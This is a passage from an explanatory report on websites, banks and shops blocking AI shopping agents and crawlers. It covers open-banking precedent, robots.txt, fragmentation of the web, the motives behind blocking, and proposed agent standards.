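4. The bank has to give access without demanding a contract. It can refuse if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorized access, but it has to report the refusal to its regulator.
5. If a payment turns out to be unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault.

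The certificate identifies the company, and the customer's confirmation separately shows what the customer allowed. Companies have a reason to comply with the duty to identify themselves because it comes with a right of entry.

Banks could either build an API or let certified companies use the ordinary online-banking pages, and many built APIs that worked poorly. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to spell out which obstacles were illegal, such as making customers authenticate more often than they would on the bank's own site. Regulators ended up defining details as small as when an API counts as down (when five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds).

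Some security rules were also a nuisance. Customers had to reconfirm a budgeting app's access every 90 days until the EU extended the interval to 180 days in 2023. For someone with accounts at three banks, that reduced the confirmations from 12 a year to about six.

Services of this kind did become popular in some places, including Britain, where they had about 15 million users by mid-2025. Britain kept the rules after leaving the EU, and had already made its nine largest banks adopt a common API standard. The standard probably helped, though Britain differs from other countries in other ways too.

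A version for agents would have to be much looser. Banks already have regulators, and most offer the same few functions, while there are millions of shops selling everything from kettles to concert tickets. Few small shops could afford to build and maintain an API. It would suit them better to let agents use the ordinary pages with a certificate, and the agents could identify themselves through Web Bot Auth. Somebody would still have to license the operators and settle disputes.

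Licensing would also favour large operators. Meta and OpenAI could easily get a certificate and insurance, but someone who had written an agent for their own use could not. A law could reduce that problem by requiring certificates only for hosted agents that log in to other people's accounts, where the risk of misuse and the legal uncertainty are greatest. The case for requiring a website to admit certified agents is much stronger for a dominant marketplace than for a kettle shop, whose customers can easily buy elsewhere.

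## Are defences against agents dividing the open web?

US companies are generally allowed to block agents by technical means, and several large ones did so in the autumn of 2026. If enough sites make different choices about whom to admit, the web divides, with the same public page or service available to some software, users or regions but not others.

A researcher could measure this by sending a person with Chrome, a Muse agent and one of OpenAI's dots to the same product page on each of 1,000 sites. For any two visitors A and B,

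division between A and B = sites that serve exactly one of them / sites tested

Suppose all 1,000 sites serve Chrome, 900 serve Muse, 880 serve the dot, and 850 serve both agents. Then 50 sites serve Muse but not the dot, and 30 serve the dot but not Muse, so the division between the two agents is 8%. The division between Chrome and Muse is 10%. If sites were refusing agents in general, the division would be large between Chrome and each agent but small between agents. The division between agents would also grow if sites were choosing among operators.

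The evidence on agents is much rougher than this. It consists mostly of company statements and users' complaints, which can show that refusals happen but not how common they are. Counting sites would also understate the effect of a refusal by a company as large as Amazon.

### Who refused agents, and why

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, 12 days after its launch. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and that it collected account data. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Both companies could be right, since a password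 that the agent can't see may still be stored on Meta's computers.

The banks' objection was also about logins. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying that letting in any outside agent is "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank turns away agents that use customers' logins but still lets customers share their data through open-banking providers, which connect other companies' apps to bank accounts. Muse may therefore be able to show users their bank balance but not move their money.

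Charles Schwab made a similar distinction. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the broker sees a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times in a week, and blocks it. Schwab does let language models connect through an MCP server, where it controls the login and doesn't let them move money. Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits, and *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo do too.

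Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to an October article in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). In the Taiwanese news report *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手*, 何 (2026) writes that Yelp expects such licences to bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

Delta's position is less clear. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing agents from booking tickets. But InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, says Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no system for bookings by outside agents, and didn't confirm that it was deliberately blocking any. According to 何, Delta is evaluating the technology.

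Yelp's and Amazon's refusals are better evidence that the open web is dividing than the banks' refusals are. Anyone can read Yelp's reviews and Amazon's product pages, but bank accounts were never open to strangers or their software.

Some of these companies' competitors made the opposite choice. Robinhood, a broker that competes with Schwab, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. Walmart, Best Buy, Gap and Sephora let Muse shop on their sites. Booking Holdings refuses to work with agents, reportedly because it can't guarantee hotel rooms, verify travellers' identities or handle complicated cancellations through them. Its rival Expedia does work with them, so a traveller's agent might be able to book a room through Expedia but not the same room through Booking.

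### Blocks that nobody intended

Muse has also had trouble on the website of Walmart, one of Meta's partners. Walmart sometimes asks visitors to confirm that they are human, though according to InternetUA, it says it didn't design these checks to stop Muse. As the earlier false-alarm calculation showed, an automation detector will catch customers' agents along with the bots it was built to catch.

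Users have also reported that agents that used to work on Cars.com and Amtrak no longer do. Without a statement from either company, these failures could be deliberate blocks, accidents or faults in the agents.

Ana's agent comes back without a kettle whether the shop blocked it by accident or on purpose, but the remedy depends on which it was. If the block was accidental, a signed request could let the shop recognize the agent and exempt it. If the shop has decided to refuse the agent, a signature only makes it easier to refuse. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by sending each agent to a site twice, once with a signature and once without. Sites that admitted only the signed visit would probably have been blocking by mistake.

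### The longer record for crawlers

Restrictions on crawlers go back much further, and researchers have measured them. Site owners have traditionally stated their wishes in robots.txt, a public text file. To keep out GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, a site writes:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash means every page on the site. Longreads' *The text file that runs the internet* (2024) describes the file as a "gentleperson's agreement" that had lasted 30 years. The file can't enforce its rules, so it works only if a crawler is programmed to read it, find the rules listed under the crawler's name and follow them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* notes that ignoring the file isn't illegal in itself and that several investigations suggest some AI companies do ignore it.

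Robots.txt is even less useful against an agent that looks like Chrome. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon had to rely on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no user-agent name to list in the file.

Sites began restricting AI crawlers soon after AI companies published the crawlers' names. Axios' *Major websites are blocking AI crawlers from accessing their content* (2023) reported that nearly 20% of the 1,000 most popular sites were blocking them by the end of August 2023, the month OpenAI introduced GPTBot. A year later, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 sites. About 5% had changed robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, but 28% of the most actively maintained sources had done so. The two studies covered different sets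 of sites, so their figures don't show a trend.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of the reputable news sites they studied disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the sites that spread misinformation. On average, the reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers and the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

A crawler that obeys these files can therefore see a worse selection of the web than a person does. Out of 100 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites, a crawler on all the block lists would lose 60 of the reputable sites and 9 of the others. Reputable sites would fall from half of what it could read to 40 out of 131, or about 31%. The effect on any real crawler is smaller because sites don't all ban the same crawlers.

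Some of these bans may also affect people who have asked an assistant a question. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) distinguishes between crawlers that collect training data, those that supply AI search engines, and those, such as ChatGPT-User, that fetch pages for an assistant. A site can ban GPTBot and admit ChatGPT-User, but an owner who copies a long list of AI bots into robots.txt may ban both.

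In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This matters because Cloudflare serves a large share of the web and many site owners never change default settings. Cloudflare also began testing pay per crawl, which lets a site answer a crawler's page request with a price and the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay.

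### Harm to people who aren't the target

EFF argues that restrictions on crawlers threaten much more than AI companies. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old pages, and shoppers use them to compare prices. Society could lose these uses, but the examples don't show how much it has already lost.

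Reddit has twice introduced restrictions that affected services other than their main target. In 2024 it tightened its rules for crawlers, and several search engines could no longer show its recent posts. Google, which had signed a licensing deal with Reddit, still could. In 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Reddit is only one company, so these cases don't show how much archives and small search engines have lost across the web.

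Some websites blocked people who hide their internet address long before AI agents appeared. Khattak, Fifield and colleagues reported in 2016 that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular sites refused users of the Tor anonymity network or gave them a worse service. A new survey could use that figure as a baseline to find out whether defences against AI have raised that share. It would have to test VPNs and screen readers separately, because sites detect them in different ways.

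The writer Molly White fears that sites will go "too far in the anti-human direction" to keep AI companies from copying their work. *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, a blog post that quotes White, gives the example of 404 Media, which made readers register before they could load an article. The post calls that a poor experience for everyone but considers it fair to list AI bots in robots.txt. That distinction seems sensible, since a line in robots.txt, unlike a registration wall, doesn't affect human readers.

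### Do the sites' reasons hold up?

The banks' concern about fraud is justified when an agent can move money. Hostile web pages can mislead agents, and a customer may never recover money sent to a thief. The concern is weaker when an agent can only read, and the banks' rules reflect that. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August but required users to approve each trade and barred the assistants from withdrawing money.

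Some crimes people mention in this debate have little to do with customers' agents. Hong cites a research note about a gang that allegedly used three open-source agents to break into at least 27 organizations, two of which lost over 600,000 card records between them. A bank wouldn't stop that gang by refusing Muse.

Liability is a more complicated reason to refuse agents. 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that no US federal law fully settles how an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user should share a loss. Dimon says customers who give an agent access must take responsibility for that decision. If so, the bank wouldn't bear the loss, and liability would be a weak reason to refuse. But the bank would first have to show that an agent made the transfer, and Tom's Hardware reports that banks struggle to tell agents from customers. Giving agents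 access through tokens that name them would help, which is a good argument for Schwab's approach over a complete ban.

Banks may also have a financial motive to block agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If agents moved idle money to wherever it earned most, the banks might have to pay interest to keep it. An extra 1.5% on those deposits would cost them $24 billion a year. A customer who moved $5,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn $200 a year in interest instead of $5.

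Wells Fargo's chief executive has called the fear that agents will move customers' deposits elsewhere completely overblown, since customers can already switch online within minutes. But many don't bother, and an agent would do it for them. Banning agents from moving money protects customers from theft and also protects the bank's low-interest deposits, so we can't tell from the banks' behaviour which motive matters more.

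Server costs are a good reason to restrict crawlers, but not to refuse personal agents. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, explains that AI crawlers visit more pages than older crawlers did, and visit them more intensively. Each visit costs the site money and brings in none of the advertising income that a human visit would. But agents like Muse made under 1% of the "AI agent" requests in DataDome's figures, and a shop can recover the cost of serving Ana's agent when the agent buys a kettle.

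Agents threaten advertising income and sales of extras. Amazon complains that they bypass the personalized parts of its pages, and airlines earn money by offering upgrades and bags during booking. However, some of the site's loss benefits the customer, because Ana may prefer not to see those offers. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys other brands' products on their websites, so Amazon can't consistently object to shopping agents in general, although it can still object to an agent that ignores a site's refusal.

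### How strong is the agent makers' case?

Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). How much the company loses depends on what the customer does next. Amazon loses nothing if Ana visits the site herself when Muse can't, and it can still show her advertisements, but it loses the sale if she buys from Walmart instead.

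Few customers are currently at stake. Agents made up about 0.2% of visitors in the best available sample, and Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says clients show little interest in giving agents their logins. Wurster's count of blocked attempts probably understates that interest, since a client whose agent fails once may not try again. The count also leaves out any agent that Schwab mistook for a client.

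Refusing agents would cost companies more if agents became common. 何 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents could account for as much as 20% of US online shopping by 2030, or $385 billion. A small shop that refused them could lose up to a fifth of its online sales, while a dominant one might keep most of those customers. Dominant companies are therefore best able to refuse agents, and their refusals also limit people's choice the most.

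Agent makers also say that Ana should be free to choose her assistant. Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, finds this fairly persuasive, because Amazon couldn't stop a human assistant from shopping for someone. But Gruber suspects that Meta prevents other companies' agents from using Instagram and Facebook. If so, Meta is asking Amazon for access that it wouldn't give other companies.

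### Who could afford each outcome?

Sites could settle on blocking agents generally, contracting with chosen operators, charging for each request, or adopting an open standard that any agent can meet. Each approach addresses different complaints and leaves different people out.

| Outcome | What a site gets from it | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| General blocking | Protects its advertising and direct contact with customers | Sites whose customers will come in person anyway |
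| Admission by contract | Agreed limits, and an agreement on who pays for mistakes | Large operators and large sites |
| Payment per request | Income to replace advertising | Operators with paying users, but few archives or volunteer projects |
| Open standard | A reliable way to learn whom an agent acts for and what it may do | Potentially anyone, if sites accept agents they don't know |

Blocking agents in general seems to have few drawbacks now, but that may change. Operators would have more reason to make their agents look like people, and sites would respond with more checks, which human visitors would also have to pass. Local agents would be the hardest to keep out because they already use their owners' browsers and IP addresses.

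Contracts favour large operators because much of their cost is fixed. If each contract takes $5,000 of lawyers' and programmers' time, an operator that wants access to 1,000 sites would spend $5 million. That is 50 cents for each of Muse's 10 million users, but $5,000 per user for an operator with 1,000 users.

Payment per request treats operators more equally. If a site charged 1 cent a page, an agent that read 30 pages to compare kettles would cost its operator 30 cents, whether the operator was Meta or a two-person company. But the fees would be ruinous for an operator that reads many pages and has no sales to cover them. The Internet Archive had saved a trillion web pages by October 2025, which would have cost it $1 billion at a tenth of a cent each. Sites could exempt archives, but someone would have to decide which organizations qualify.

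The most prominent attempt at an open standard for personal agents is Personal Agent Protocol, also known as Poppy. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Meta is developing it with Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software. Walmart, Stripe, Shopify, Instinct, Genesys and Rocket are partners. The companies planned to publish version 0.1 in October 2026. As they describe it, a visit would go like this:

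1. Ana's agent arrives as a guest and can ask whether a kettle is in stock or how returns work.
2. If it needs her account, she signs in through OAuth and gives it either read-only access or permission to make changes.
3. The shop decides whether the agent works through the ordinary website, an API or an agent of the shop's own.
4. If the agent comes back later to change an order, the shop can treat this as part of the same visit.

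This would answer Amazon's complaints about unidentified agents and stored passwords. It wouldn't restore lost advertising, and the first version leaves payments for later. Permission to make changes is also much broader than permission to buy one kettle for up to $80, so a spending limit would have to come from somewhere else. Walmart has announced its own solution, Agent Profiles. Customers can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy up to a limit they set (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026).

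Personal Agent Protocol should be fairly inexpensive for operators to adopt, because OAuth software is widely available. Small shops also wouldn't need to build an API, because agents would use the existing website. If Shopify added the protocol for all its merchants, they might have almost nothing to do, but a shop that runs its own site would need a programmer.

The bigger uncertainty is whether sites would admit every agent that followed the standard, because the protocol lets businesses decide what agents may do. Walmart could accept Muse and refuse an agent Ana wrote herself, even if both followed the rules. An open standard would then make contracts easier to carry out, but they would still be necessary.

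Competing standards could also divide the web. In its documentation for AP2, Google warned that without a common payment protocol, large retailers would build their own arrangements, people's agents would work only at some shops, and small merchants would struggle with the cost of supporting every arrangement. Google was promoting its own protocol, but the concern is reasonable. Stripe and Shopify, which can afford to support two protocols, have already joined both Personal Agent Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols for agents. Small shops would benefit most from having only one protocol to support.
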